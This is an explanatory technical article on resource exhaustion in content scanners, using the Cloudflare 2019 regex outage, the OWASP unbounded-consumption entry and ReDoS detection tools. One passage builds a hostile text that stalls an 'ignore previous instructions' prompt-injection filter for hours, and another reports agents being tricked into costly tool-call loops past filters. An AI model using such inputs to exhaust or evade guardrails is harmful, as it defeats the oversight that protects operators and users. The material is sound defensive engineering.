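# Resource exhaustion in content scanners: size caps, safe patterns, decompression limits and time limits

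## What content scanners do and how they can be overloaded

A content scanner inspects content and returns a verdict before the content goes further. For example, a mail server's virus scanner opens each attachment and compares it with known malicious code, and the server uses the verdict to decide whether to deliver the message. A web application firewall searches each request to a website for signs of common attacks before the request reaches the site's own software. Products built on large language models use a newer kind of scanner called a guardrail, which is placed before, after or around a language model or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling other software). Guardrails typically search for personal data, abusive language or prompt injection, which is text that changes a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend.

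All of these programs process material that strangers chose. The material determines how much processor time and memory the work uses, and sometimes how much money it costs. Someone who knows how a scanner operates can therefore write an input that occupies it for far longer than its designers planned, and occasionally a harmless input does the same by accident. The scanner then has no verdict, so every scanner's designer has to decide in advance whether to let such content through or block it. Where a designer hasn't considered this, a default setting determines what happens.

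### One document on its way through

Suppose a customer of an insurance company uploads a ZIP archive to the company's claims assistant, a chatbot built on a language model. The archive holds a Word report and a few photographs.

The scanner first receives the file, keeping a network connection open and storing the incoming bytes in memory or on disk until the last one arrives. A very large upload can fill the disk, and a very slow one ties up the connection.

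Next, the scanner unpacks the file. A modern Word document is itself a ZIP archive of smaller files, so the scanner has to unpack at least twice to reach the text. The unpacked data may be far larger than the original file and can exhaust memory or disk space. A decompression bomb, a small compressed file that expands to an enormous size, exploits this step.

The scanner then decodes the pieces into a form that the later steps can compare. It strips the formatting tags from the report, converts coded characters into plain ones and turns each photograph into pixels. Decoding uses processor time, and decoding images can also use a lot of memory. A picture of 12,000 by 12,000 pixels takes up 432 million bytes at three bytes per pixel, even if its file is small.

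Once the scanner has the text, it searches it for patterns. Most scanners use regular expressions, a compact notation for describing strings of characters. For example, `[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{6}` matches two capital letters followed by six digits, which might be the form of a policy number. A large scanner applies hundreds or thousands of such patterns to every item. The processor time this takes is hard to predict because many pattern engines use backtracking, which means that when one way to match the text fails, they go back and try another. With some patterns, there are an astronomical number of ways to try on a short piece of text.

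Some scanners then run a classifier, a statistical model that sorts text into categories such as "prompt injection" and "harmless". If the classifier is a language model, it processes text as tokens, which are words and fragments of words. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window), and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. A long report can therefore exceed the window or be expensive to scan. If a company runs the classifier on its own machines, a long report uses up processor time and memory instead.

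The verdict itself uses almost no resources, but until it arrives, the archive occupies a worker, one of a fixed number of parallel processes in the scanner. Workers are an easily overlooked resource, and they can run out while the machine still has spare memory and disk space. A scanner with eight workers that each need 10 milliseconds per item can handle 800 items a second. Eight items that take 30 seconds each will occupy every worker for half a minute, long enough to scan about 24,000 ordinary items. Those items now wait in a queue, which uses memory, or the programs that sent them stop waiting.

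### Why scanners are exposed

A content scanner has much less freedom than most software to protect itself by refusing unusual input. A payroll system can reject every file that does not follow its template, but a scanner exists to open unusual files, since attackers often hide content in odd formats or under several layers of packing. Supporting more formats also exposes more of the scanner's code to untrusted input.

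A scanner usually sits in the path of every request, so when it stalls, the service behind it stalls too, even if nothing is wrong with the service itself. Many users also share the same scanner, so one sender's slow file delays everyone else's. With a commercial firewall, those users may be thousands of separate companies.

An AI agent fetches web pages, opens documents and receives results from other programs, and a guardrail may have to check all of that. The person who wrote an input that is slow to scan may have no account with the service. A limit on requests per account would then count against the innocent user whose agent fetched the page.

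### Cost asymmetry and growth rates

The simplest way to overload a scanner is to send it more ordinary items than it can process. Sending such a flood takes about as much work as processing it, and the attacker has to double the traffic to double the scanner's work. Floods still succeed, often because the attacker uses other people's machines, but the defences are well understood. The operator can limit requests from each source or add capacity.

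Other attacks use inputs that take much less work to send than to process. In an algorithmic complexity attack, for example, the sender picks an input that triggers the worst case of the target's algorithm. A few small inputs may be enough, so a limit on the number of requests will not stop the attack.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach described this class of attack in their 2003 paper *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*. One of their targets was a scanner, the network intrusion detector Bro. Bro kept records in a hash table, which finds an entry in about one step as long as the entries are spread evenly over its slots. Crosby and Wallach computed packets whose entries all fell into the same slot, so Bro had to search an ever longer list to add each new one. They sent less data than a dial-up modem could carry, but after six minutes Bro was using all of its processor time and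 dropping as much as 71% of its traffic.

The mathematical worst case depends on how fast the work grows with the length of the input, written *n*. An algorithm that goes through a text once takes about *n* steps, which is linear growth. If it starts again from every position and continues to the end each time, the total is proportional to *n*², which is quadratic growth. The single overfull slot in Bro's table made the work grow quadratically with the number of entries. One more nested repetition makes the growth cubic. Growth is exponential when each additional character doubles the number of possibilities to try. The table gives the number of steps in each case, leaving out constant factors.

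| Length of input (*n*) | Linear (*n*) | Quadratic (*n*²) | Cubic (*n*³) | Exponential (2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 8,000 | about 1 million |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | a number of 302 digits |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 1,000 trillion | a number of 30,103 digits |

At 100 million steps a second, the linear algorithm processes 100,000 characters in a thousandth of a second. The quadratic one takes 100 seconds for the same text, and the cubic one takes nearly four months. The exponential algorithm becomes too slow on much shorter text, taking a hundredth of a second for 20 characters but about three hours for 40.

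An input-size cap limits how much content the scanner will inspect, but its usefulness depends on how fast the work grows with input length. With a cap of 10,000 characters, quadratic work takes at most about one second per item, which may be tolerable, but cubic work can still take nearly three hours. A cap is useless against exponential growth, because any cap low enough to help would also exclude ordinary sentences. Testing often misses the problem because, on a ten-character sample, the cubic and exponential algorithms take almost the same number of steps and both finish too quickly for anyone to notice.

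A small input can force a large amount of work even when the program processing it is efficient. When a program unpacks a decompression bomb, its work may grow only in proportion to the unpacked data, but that data is many times larger than what the sender transmitted. AI agents are also vulnerable because one request can set off a long series of paid operations. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) describes a study, *Beyond Max Tokens*, in which attackers drew agents into runaway chains of calls to outside tools, raising the cost of a single query by a factor of up to 658. The attack got past filters on prompts and outputs, and it is hard to notice because the agents still completed their tasks.

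### Failing open and failing closed

A scanner fails open when it cannot finish checking content but lets it through as usual.

A scanner fails closed when it blocks any content it could not finish checking. Nothing passes without a complete inspection, but harmless content is also blocked if it is too large or too slow to check.

### Unbounded consumption in OWASP's lists

In software built on language models, this family of risks is usually called unbounded consumption. The name comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. Unbounded consumption was tenth and last in its 2025 list for such applications. According to OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the risk arises when an application lets users "conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one run of the model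 on an input. It can lead to loss of service, financial loss and theft of the model.

Several examples in the OWASP entry would be familiar to anyone who runs a scanner. Attackers may send floods of inputs of varying length, inputs that exceed the context window, or queries that require unusually heavy processing. The entry also lists "denial of wallet", in which an attacker exploits pay-per-use pricing to run up the provider's bill. The other examples mostly concern copying a model using its answers rather than overloading it.

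Of the fifteen mitigations in the 2025 entry, four carry over to scanners most directly:

- Input validation keeps inputs within reasonable size limits, which for a scanner means an input-size cap.
- Timeouts and throttling put an end to operations that run too long.
- Resource allocation management prevents any single user or request from taking an excessive share, for instance by limiting the memory one scan may use or the workers one customer may occupy.
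- Graceful degradation keeps part of the system working under heavy load, so that it does not fail completely.

Rate limits, monitoring and limits on queued actions are also sensible for scanners, as for nearly any online service. Much of the remaining advice, such as watermarking outputs or hiding a model's token probabilities, guards against theft or misuse of the model and is irrelevant to slow scans.

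OWASP wrote the entry about running models, so applying it to scanners is an inference. The entry mentions input filters in one example and one attack scenario, both times as something an attacker exploits or bypasses to extract information about the model. It does not mention that the filter itself might run out of processor time. The inference is safe where a guardrail is itself a language model, since every scan then runs a model. For a virus scanner or a set of firewall patterns, it rests on analogy. The analogy is good for size limits and timeouts, which work the same way on any program, but weaker for graceful degradation. A chatbot that degrades gracefully might give shorter answers, whereas a scanner that is only partly working leaves some content unchecked, and the advice to maintain "partial functionality" does not settle whether that content should pass.

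OWASP (2026) published the next edition of the list at the beginning of August 2026, with unbounded consumption in sixth place as LLM06:2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to a change of framing, from denial of service to cost asymmetry. In the new wording, attackers can trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves" through crafted prompts, stolen credentials or manipulated workflows. Several developments since the previous edition multiply the cost of a single input: models that produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, requests that include images or sound, and connections that let a model call outside tools. *淺談OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications-Unbounded Consumption* (jj900314, 2026) points out that the entry also covers the abuse of very large contexts.

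According to Invicti, OWASP no longer considers it sufficient to limit the number of requests, and now recommends controls that count tokens, caps on spending, and circuit breakers that halt an agent when its consumption becomes abnormal. The practical reason, Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs, is that a single request to an agent can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, and a failed step may repeat many times. Cohen would add budgets per user and per session, limits on the number of steps and tool calls, and timeouts. These limits are needed even when no one means harm, because an agent caught in a loop does the same damage as an attacker.

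The new framing of cost asymmetry suits scanners better than the old one of "excessive inferences", which suggests a user who asks for too much. A 40-character string that occupies a pattern engine for three hours is an example of cost asymmetry. The definition has changed less than the framing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* still describes the 2026 risk in terms of excessive and uncontrolled inferences, so applying the entry to a scanner without a model still takes some interpretation.

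The rise from tenth to sixth place should be treated with some caution as evidence. Earlier editions used only expert judgment. For this one, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The experts' vote makes up three-quarters of each final ranking and the incident record one-quarter. The project's leaders told ReversingLabs they did not want a single noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgment.

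That judgment rests on a small survey, though. Hundreds of people contributed to the document, but the survey covered roughly 29 experts, according to RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026), by Rock Lambros, who leads the project with Steve Wilson. The experts' ranking also agreed poorly with the incident record. Lambros reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may agree no better than chance, or moderately well. A move of four places in such a ranking is weak evidence about whether overload has become more common.

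Lambros thinks public incident databases undercount prompt injection because they record specific flaws in specific versions of products, and prompt injection rarely takes that form. If he is right, the databases probably cover overloaded pattern engines better than inflated bills from model providers. A slow pattern in a named version of a scanner fits the form very well, whereas an inflated bill may involve no faulty product to name.

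### The matching weakness classes

Vulnerability databases sort such flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software defect maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The general class for these flaws is CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption. OWASP's 2025 entry, in its Japanese translation *LLM10:2025 無制限の消費 (Unbounded Consumption)*, lists CWE-400 among its references, along with two techniques from MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on machine learning. These techniques, "Denial of ML Service" and "Cost Harvesting", correspond to the two kinds of damage, an outage and a bill.

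Two classes narrower than CWE-400 apply to particular steps of a scan. CWE-1333, inefficient regular expression complexity, covers patterns that some inputs can make extremely slow. In a regular expression denial of service (ReDoS) attack, an attacker supplies an input that takes far longer to match than its length suggests. CWE-409, improper handling of highly compressed data, covers programs that unpack a file without limiting how large it may become. A report filed under either class identifies the step of the scan that needs repair, while a report filed only under CWE-400 shows only that a resource ran out.

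## Cloudflare in 2019: one firewall pattern exhausts every processor

Cloudflare runs a network of servers that sit between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. The filtering includes a web application firewall with several thousand rules, which Cloudflare's engineers write and update. On 2 July 2019 they released a new rule that used up every processor core handling web traffic on the network worldwide. For 27 minutes, people who tried to visit a site behind Cloudflare saw an error page.

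The firewall was processing ordinary requests during the outage, and no attacker was involved. *SoK*, a review of ReDoS research by Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2024), classes the outage as a reliability problem rather than a security one, but adds that it alerted other companies to the risk of a deliberate attack.

### The 27 minutes

The new rule targeted cross-site scripting, an attack that plants JavaScript on a website so that it runs in visitors' browsers. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, by Cloudflare's chief technology officer, John Graham-Cumming (2019), gives the timeline in UTC. An engineer merged the approved change at 13:31, the automatic tests passed at 13:37, and the release system began sending the rule to the whole network at 13:42. The first alarm came three minutes later. Traffic fell by as much as 82%, according to a notice Cloudflare (2019) published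 the same day.

By 14:00, engineers had traced the load to the firewall and ruled out a new kind of attack, which some had suspected. At 14:02 they proposed switching the firewall off worldwide. They did so at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09. They then tested a corrected version in a single city and turned the firewall on again at 14:52.

Throughout the outage the rule was in "simulate" mode, in which the firewall records what a rule would have blocked but lets the requests through. Engineers use this mode to measure how often a new rule is wrong without blocking legitimate requests. A slow rule can still harm customers in this mode, because the firewall has to run the pattern to find out what it would have blocked. *Contributors, mitigators & risks*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, points out that simulated rules ran on the same machines as live ones.

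Until 14:07 the firewall in effect failed closed, although nobody had chosen that. Cloudflare's front-line servers still had spare processor cores, but they could not reach the overloaded processes behind them, so they returned errors. Engineers then made the firewall fail open by switching it off. For the next 45 minutes, requests reached customers' sites without being checked against its rules, though Cloudflare's other protections kept running. Switching it off was probably the right choice for most customers, but anyone relying on a firewall rule to cover an unpatched flaw lost that protection during that time.

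### How the pattern backtracks

The rule's pattern starts with something that can end a JavaScript value, such as a quotation mark, a digit or the word `true`. It then allows some brackets, spaces and operators, and finishes with `.*(?:.*=.*)`, the part that exhausted the processors.

In this notation, a dot matches any single character, and an asterisk matches zero or more of the preceding item, as many as possible. So `.*` matches any stretch of text, including an empty one. The symbols `(?:` and `)` only group parts of the pattern, and Graham-Cumming drops them to get the reduced pattern `.*.*=.*`, which means anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything.

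The second `.*` is redundant, since one wildcard can cover whatever two can. A backtracking engine nevertheless tries the different ways of dividing the text between them. On the three-character text `x=x`, it makes six attempts to find the equals sign:

| Attempt | First `.*` takes | Second `.*` takes | Next character | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x=x` | nothing | none, the text has ended | fails |
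| 2 | `x=` | `x` | none, the text has ended | fails |
| 3 | `x=` | nothing | `x` | fails |
| 4 | `x` | `=x` | none, the text has ended | fails |
| 5 | `x` | `=` | `x` | fails |
| 6 | `x` | nothing | `=` | succeeds |

The first wildcard initially matches the whole text. After each failure, the engine goes back to the most recent wildcard it can still shorten and shortens it by one character. When the second wildcard is empty, the engine shortens the first, and the second then matches all the remaining text. On the sixth attempt, the engine finds the equals sign, and the last `.*` matches the final `x`.

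Graham-Cumming counted 23 steps for this match with a debugging tool for the Perl programming language. He then added more x's after the equals sign. With *n* of them, the first wildcard starts with *n* + 2 characters and gives them back one at a time. The engine therefore makes one attempt, then two, then three, and so on up to *n* + 2, which adds up to (*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)/2 attempts. Each attempt costs about two steps, and the formula *n*² + 7*n* + 15 gives exactly the step counts in the report:

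| x's after the equals sign (*n*) | Attempts to find `=` | Steps (*n*² + 7*n* + 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 23 |
| 2 | 10 | 33 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 |
| 20 | 253 | 555 |
| 10,000 (calculated) | 50,025,003 | 100,070,015 |

For 10,000 characters the sum is 100,000,000 + 70,000 + 15. At 100 million steps a second, checking one request against one pattern would occupy a processor core for a full second. A long web form can easily reach that length, and a server has to handle many requests every second.

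### When there is nothing to find

All of these texts match. Texts that don't match, which the report's appendix also covers, take far longer. The engine needs 4,067 steps to find no match for `.*.*=.*` in a text of 20 x's with no equals sign.

The reason is that a pattern may match anywhere in a text, so after trying every division from the first character, the engine starts again from the second, then the third, and so on to the end. The reported total fits a formula in which a start with *m* characters left takes *m*² + 5*m* + 7 steps, which gives 507 steps from the first of the 20 x's and 7 at the very end. Added up over every start, the total grows with the cube of the text's length. By the same formula, 10,000 x's would take about 334 billion steps, or nearly an hour at 100 million a second. A production engine may take fewer steps than the debugger by first checking whether the text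 contains an equals sign.

That check would not help with Graham-Cumming's other example, `.*.*=.*;`, which someone might write to find assignments such as `foo=bar;`. The engine takes 90 steps to reject `x=x`, which has no semicolon, and 5,353 steps when 20 x's follow the equals sign. It spends 4,067 of those steps on the same work as before, starting after the equals sign and searching the 20 x's for another equals sign that isn't there.

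One popular remedy is to make the wildcards lazy, so that they take as little text as possible at first, but this can help only when the text matches. The lazy pattern `.*?.*?=.*?` matches `x=x` in 11 steps, even with 20 x's after the equals sign. Laziness only changes the order in which the engine tries the divisions. If none of them works, the engine has to try them all, and the lazy version of the semicolon pattern still takes 5,353 steps.

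Cloudflare's *Making the WAF 40% faster* (2020) explains that almost all requests are harmless and match no rule. The firewall therefore has to run most of its rules on nearly every request. A rule author who tests a pattern on a few attacks it should catch is timing successful matches, which take less time than the failed matches that are normal in use.

The same article describes the 2019 pattern as having "exponential execution time", but the reported counts grow only with the square or the cube of the length. Bhuiyan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two short patterns. A backtracking engine rejects a run of a's followed by a b in quadratic time with `a*a*` and in exponential time with `(aa*)*`, where each additional `a` can either continue the current group or begin a new one. Cloudflare's pattern had no such nesting, so a check that looked only for exponential patterns would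 have missed it.

### Why nothing stopped the rule

Graham-Cumming lists eleven causes. Some concern alarms and communication with customers, but several are about the design of the scanner.

The firewall once had a safeguard against patterns that used too much processor time. Engineers removed it by mistake a few weeks before the outage, while restructuring the code to make the firewall use less processor time. Surfing Complexity asks whether the safeguard was the reason no earlier rule had caused an outage. If it was, engineers may have been adding slow patterns to the rule set for years without anyone noticing.

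Graham-Cumming does not say how the safeguard worked. One common safeguard limits the work done in a single match. Cloudflare had written its firewall in the programming language Lua. OpenResty, which makes software for running Lua on web servers, describes a setting that stops a match after a chosen number of basic operations, such as 100,000. If one operation corresponds roughly to one step in Graham-Cumming's counts, that limit would have stopped the reduced pattern when the input reached a little over 300 characters.

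Such a limit applies to each match separately, so a few thousand rules that each stop just short of it could still occupy a core for several seconds. The program also has to handle abandoned matches. In OpenResty's sample code, the matching function returns both a match and an error. A firewall that checks only the match will treat an abandoned search as one that found no match, and so unintentionally fail open.

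Cloudflare used PCRE, a widely used backtracking engine that did not guarantee fast matching. The rule's author and reviewer could not tell from the pattern alone how much processor time it would use. Surfing Complexity notes that a regular expression specifies what to find but not how the engine will find it, so a reader has to know the engine to judge the speed.

The test suite sent the firewall a huge collection of requests and checked that it blocked the attacks and let the rest through. It did not measure processor time, and according to the logs, the whole suite took no longer than usual with the new rule. If the test requests were short, that would explain it, because the rule would have added only a few hundred steps, too few to notice.

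Cloudflare then released the rule worldwide all at once. It released its ordinary software in stages, first to a location that only its employees used, then to a small group of non-paying customers, then to three test locations with mixed traffic, and finally to everyone. Firewall rules skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks. They went out through the system that distributes customers' settings, which delivered 99% of changes to every machine within 2.29 seconds. This rule was not urgent, but the procedure still allowed a global release.

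Finally, Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so the outage prevented engineers from logging in to their control panel or reaching the system that builds new releases. They had to use a bypass that few of them had practised. Some had also lost their access rights because a security feature disables the credentials of people who rarely use the control panel. Even with normal access, withdrawing the single rule would have been slow because it required running the firewall's complete build process twice. The worldwide off switch was the quickest option, but it still took five minutes to use.

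### What Cloudflare changed

By the time the report appeared, Cloudflare had restored the safeguard, and its engineers had checked all 3,868 managed rules by hand for others that might backtrack excessively. It planned to add timing measurements for every rule to its test suite by 19 July. By 31 July it meant to replace the pattern engine with RE2 or the Rust language's engine, both of which guarantee that matching time grows no faster than the length of the text. It also promised to release rules in stages, except during active attacks, and to make its control panel reachable when the network was down.

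Cloudflare switched engines that same month. A year later, it reported that the change had made no measurable difference to total processor use but had sped up the slowest few per cent of inspections. One would expect this if most patterns were harmless and a few were occasionally very slow. The change caused a memory problem at first because the new store of prepared patterns was too large.

The timing measurements are the easiest of these remedies to copy, but they need different test texts, which have to be long and should include some that narrowly fail to match. It also helps to run each rule on a text and then on one twice as long. The time should double for a linear pattern, and rise about fourfold for a quadratic one and eightfold for a cubic one. These ratios are misleading on short texts. Going from 10 to 20 x's only triples the steps for Cloudflare's reduced pattern, from 185 to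 555.

Some scanners already measure how much processing time each rule takes. *Rule Profiling*, part of the manual for the open-source intrusion detection engine Suricata, describes a report that gives each rule's average time and its longest single inspection. The longest time is more useful here, because a rule that is very slow on one request in a million can still have a good average. By 2020 Cloudflare was also timing its rules in operation and had set limits on how much delay they could add.

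### A rule update is an input too

ADTmag's *Malformed Stack Overflow Post Chokes Regex, Crashes Site* (2016) describes a similar outage at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The site used a pattern to trim spaces from the ends of lines, and someone submitted a post with about 20,000 consecutive whitespace characters in the middle of a line. The engine ran through all of them, found that the line did not end there, and started again from the second character. Repeating this took 20,000 + 19,999 + 19,998 and so on, or about 200 million checks. The system that distributed visitors among the servers checked each server's health by loading the home page, and it removed servers until the whole site was down.

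Cloudflare's outage began with a new pattern, unlike Stack Overflow's, which began with a new post. The work in a scan depends on both the pattern and the text, so either can overload a scanner. A slow pattern can do more damage because it runs on every request to every machine, while a slow document occupies only one worker.

Companies nevertheless tend to check rules less strictly than software, because they think of them as data. An update to the security company CrowdStrike's detection rules crashed Windows computers on 19 July 2024. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explicitly distinguishes these rules from software, calling them "configuration data". For one type of rule, the program that applied the rules supplied 20 values to examine, but the type's definition allowed for 21. The test rules and all the earlier real ones accepted any value in the 21st position,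 so the program never had to read it. When a new rule required a particular value there, the program read past the end of its list and crashed the computer.

That was a memory error rather than an overload, but the tests had missed it in much the same way, because their material was too easy. CrowdStrike then added a check on the length of the list and began testing every new rule. Previously, it had stress-tested only the first of each type. It now also releases rules to successively larger groups of machines, measuring the effect on each group before moving to the next.

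Cloudflare's present schedule for firewall rules looks similar. Its *WAF changelog overview* says that new rules normally spend a week in a logging-only mode before they can block anything. But this is the "simulate" mode of 2019 under another name, and a slow pattern would use just as much processor time in it. The damage from a slow rule depends on how many machines run it at first.

Progress here took much longer. In December 2025, after two more outages, Cloudflare acknowledged in *Code Orange* (2025) that configuration changes still reached the whole network within seconds, without the staged release required for software. Access controls and circular dependencies had again slowed recovery. In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that most of its internal configuration changes now go out gradually and that an automatic system reverses them if it detects a problem. The company had also set up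 backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees had practised using it.

Staged release will never cover every rule. When attackers are already exploiting a new flaw, delaying a rule leaves customers exposed, and Cloudflare still allows emergency releases outside the weekly schedule. Emergency rules must instead rely on checks that take only seconds, such as an automatic timing test, and on limits within the firewall itself.

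## Rewriting slow patterns and checking them

A rule author can usually rewrite a slow pattern so that it finds the same text in far fewer steps. For example, Cloudflare's reduced pattern `.*.*=.*` matches exactly the lines that contain an equals sign. A firewall that only checks whether a line matches could search for `=` alone, which takes one pass through the text. Most rewrites are harder, and some change what the pattern matches.

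### What makes a pattern slow

A backtracking engine is slow when a pattern can match the same stretch of text in many ways, because the engine tries all of them before reporting no match. In the examples below, `+` means one or more of the preceding item, and `?` makes the preceding item optional. `\d` matches any digit, `\s` any whitespace character, and `\w` any letter, digit or underscore. `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the text.

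Repetition inside repetition causes the worst slowdowns. For example, someone might use `^(\d+,?)+$` to match a list of numbers separated by commas. Because the comma is optional, the engine can read 40 digits as one long number, as 40 single-digit numbers, or as anything in between. If a letter follows the digits, the engine makes about 1.1 trillion attempts before it fails, which takes three hours at 100 million a second. The pattern `^\d+(,\d+)*,?$` matches the same lists but starts a new number only after a comma, so the engine fails after 40 attempts on the same input.

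Adjacent repetitions that accept the same characters, like the two wildcards in Cloudflare's rule, make the work grow quadratically. They are easy to overlook when something optional stands between them. In `^\s*-?\s*\d+$`, which matches a number with an optional minus sign, the two `\s*` are adjacent whenever the sign is missing. A thousand spaces followed by a letter then take 501,501 attempts. Putting the sign and the spaces after it into one optional group, `^\s*(-\s*)?\d+$`, cuts this to 1,001 and matches the same texts.

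Alternatives can overlap as well. In `^(\w|\d)+$`, where the vertical bar means "or", every digit matches both sides, so each extra digit doubles the number of attempts. Deleting the redundant alternative leaves `^\w+$`.

Finally, a pattern that is harmless from a fixed start may be slow in a search, where the engine tries every starting position. If the pattern describes a whole field, a `^` at the front leaves only one place to start. Stack Overflow's pattern searched for whitespace at the end of a line (in its simplest form, `\s+$`), which can begin anywhere, so `^` would not have helped. The pattern `(?<!\s)\s+$` stops a match from starting in the middle of a run of whitespace by requiring that the character before the match is not whitespace. On the post that took the site down, it would have needed roughly 60,000 checks instead of about 200 million.

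A narrower character class often removes the ambiguity. To find a quoted string followed by a semicolon, `"[^"]*";` is safer than `".*";`, because `[^"]` matches anything except a quotation mark, so the repetition has to end at the next one. Some engines also offer atomic groups, written `(?>...)`, and possessive quantifiers, written with an extra plus sign as in `\d++`. With either, the engine keeps the first match it finds for that part and never backtracks into it. Used carelessly, they break the pattern. For example, `".*+"` can never match anything, because `.*+` consumes the closing quotation mark along with the rest of the line. Possessive quantifiers also don't stop the engine from retrying at each starting position, so `\s++$` is still quadratic.

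### A filter for prompt injection

Suppose a guardrail searches for prompt injection with the pattern `ignore.*previous.*instructions`. An attacker sends a 100,000-character text that repeats "ignore previous " 6,250 times without line breaks and never includes the word "instructions".

Starting from one "ignore", the engine can end the first wildcard at any later "previous". For each of these, the second wildcard matches the rest of the text, then the engine backs up one character at a time, looking for "instructions". With *k* copies, there are about *k*²/2 pairs of an "ignore" and a later "previous". On average, a third of the text, or 16*k*/3 characters, follows the "previous". Multiplying these gives 16*k*³/6 steps, or *n*³/1,536, since *k* is *n*/16. For 100,000 characters, that is 6.5 × 10¹¹ steps, or 1.8 hours.

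A scanner that first checks whether the text contains "instructions" would reject this one immediately. The attacker can get around that by putting the word at the beginning, where it passes the check but cannot complete the phrase.

Replacing each `.*` with the bounded quantifier `.{0,50}` limits the work per "ignore", so doubling the text only doubles the total work. The first gap has 51 possible lengths, and at four of them (1, 17, 33 and 49 characters) it ends just before a "previous". Each of those four leads to 51 attempts at the second gap, which makes 51 + 4 × 51 = 255 steps per "ignore". For 6,250 occurrences of "ignore", the total is about 1.6 million steps.

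The bounded pattern misses phrases whose words are further apart than the bound allows. One example is "ignore, for reasons that I will explain at length below, all previous instructions", which has 55 characters between "ignore" and "previous". The scanner finishes normally and reports no match, so its logs show no sign of a problem, whereas a timeout would leave a record. Besides being faster, the bounded pattern raises fewer false alarms in long documents without line breaks, where the original also matches when the three words come from unrelated paragraphs.

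A scanner that needs to match the three words any distance apart on a line can do so with even less work. If a line contains the words in order, the third word must also appear after the first "ignore" and the first "previous" that follows it. The engine therefore never needs to backtrack to try a later "ignore" or "previous", and atomic groups prevent it from doing so. In the last row of the table, `^` matches the start of each line.

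| Pattern | Steps on the hostile text | Time at 100 million a second | Phrases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ignore.*previous.*instructions` | 650 billion | 1.8 hours | none on a single line |
| the same with `.{0,500}` | 103 million | 1 second | gaps over 500 characters |
| the same with `.{0,50}` | 1.6 million | 0.016 seconds | gaps over 50 characters |
| `^(?>.*?ignore)(?>.*?previous).*?instructions` | about 100,000 | 0.001 seconds | none on a single line |

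In an engine without atomic groups, three plain text searches give the same verdict, each starting where the previous one ended.

Bounds do not make nested repetition safe unless the maxima are very small. If the pattern is `^(a{1,50}){1,50}$` and the text is 40 a's followed by a b, the text is too short to reach either maximum, so the engine makes the same 1.1 trillion attempts as it would without them. Even with maxima of ten, 100 a's and a b allow 10 + 10² + … + 10¹⁰ attempts, about 11 billion, which take nearly two minutes. Maxima of three allow only 39. Removing the nesting works better here too, because `^a{1,2500}$` accepts the same texts as the nested version with maxima of 50 and fails after at most 2,500 attempts. In engines that do not backtrack, large bounds can increase memory use instead.

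### Tools that look for slow patterns

Cloudflare's engineers checked their rules by hand after the 2019 outage, but several research groups have written tools that do this automatically. Static tools analyse the pattern, dynamic tools generate texts and measure how long the pattern takes to process them, and hybrid tools do both.

Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools*, ran five such tools on 2,853 patterns from RegexLib, a public library that programmers copy from. They also tested patterns from programs with a known ReDoS flaw, before and after the repair. The before and after sets include every pattern in the affected code, many of them unrelated to the flaw. The table shows how many patterns each tool flagged.

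| Tool | Type | RegexLib (2,853) | Before repair (323) | After repair (330) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saferegex | static | 608 | 62 | 41 |
| RAT | static | 74 | 3 | 0 |
| ReScue | dynamic | 211, plus 680 timeouts | 27, plus 120 timeouts | 10, plus 125 timeouts |
| Revealer | hybrid | 198 | 24 | 7 |
| ReDoSHunter (neighbouring repetitions only) | hybrid | 284 | 96 | 75 |

The tools flagged 1,411 patterns, about 40% of the total. Of these, 1,051 were flagged by only one tool each, and just five were flagged by all five tools. RAT was designed to avoid false alarms, yet it flagged some patterns that every other tool passed. The researchers considered one pattern, used to recognise iPads, obviously vulnerable, but none of the tools flagged it. ReScue timed out on it, Saferegex reached no verdict and the other three found nothing wrong.

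Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of "slow". Bhuiyan and colleagues found thresholds in the research literature ranging from 10,000 steps to 10 billion, or from one second to 100. According to their review, the study that introduced ReScue assumed texts of at most 128 characters and a threshold of 100 million steps. Cloudflare's reduced pattern would count as safe by that standard, because it takes about 750,000 steps to fail on 128 x's, according to the formula that fits the 2019 step counts. The standard is reasonable for a web form with short fields, but a scanner that accepts long documents needs a tool that tests texts as long as the scanner's input-size cap.

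Mahassadi and colleagues combined the tools' verdicts because no single one was reliable. Their rule counts a pattern as vulnerable if, for instance, ReDoSHunter and Revealer both flag it, or if a static tool flags it and a dynamic tool either flags it or times out. They chose the rule after inspecting a sample by hand, so it is a sensible compromise rather than an independent measure of which patterns are vulnerable. It marks 440 RegexLib patterns (15%) as vulnerable. The article describes these as the patterns that at least one tool flagged, which cannot be right because Saferegex alone flagged 21%.

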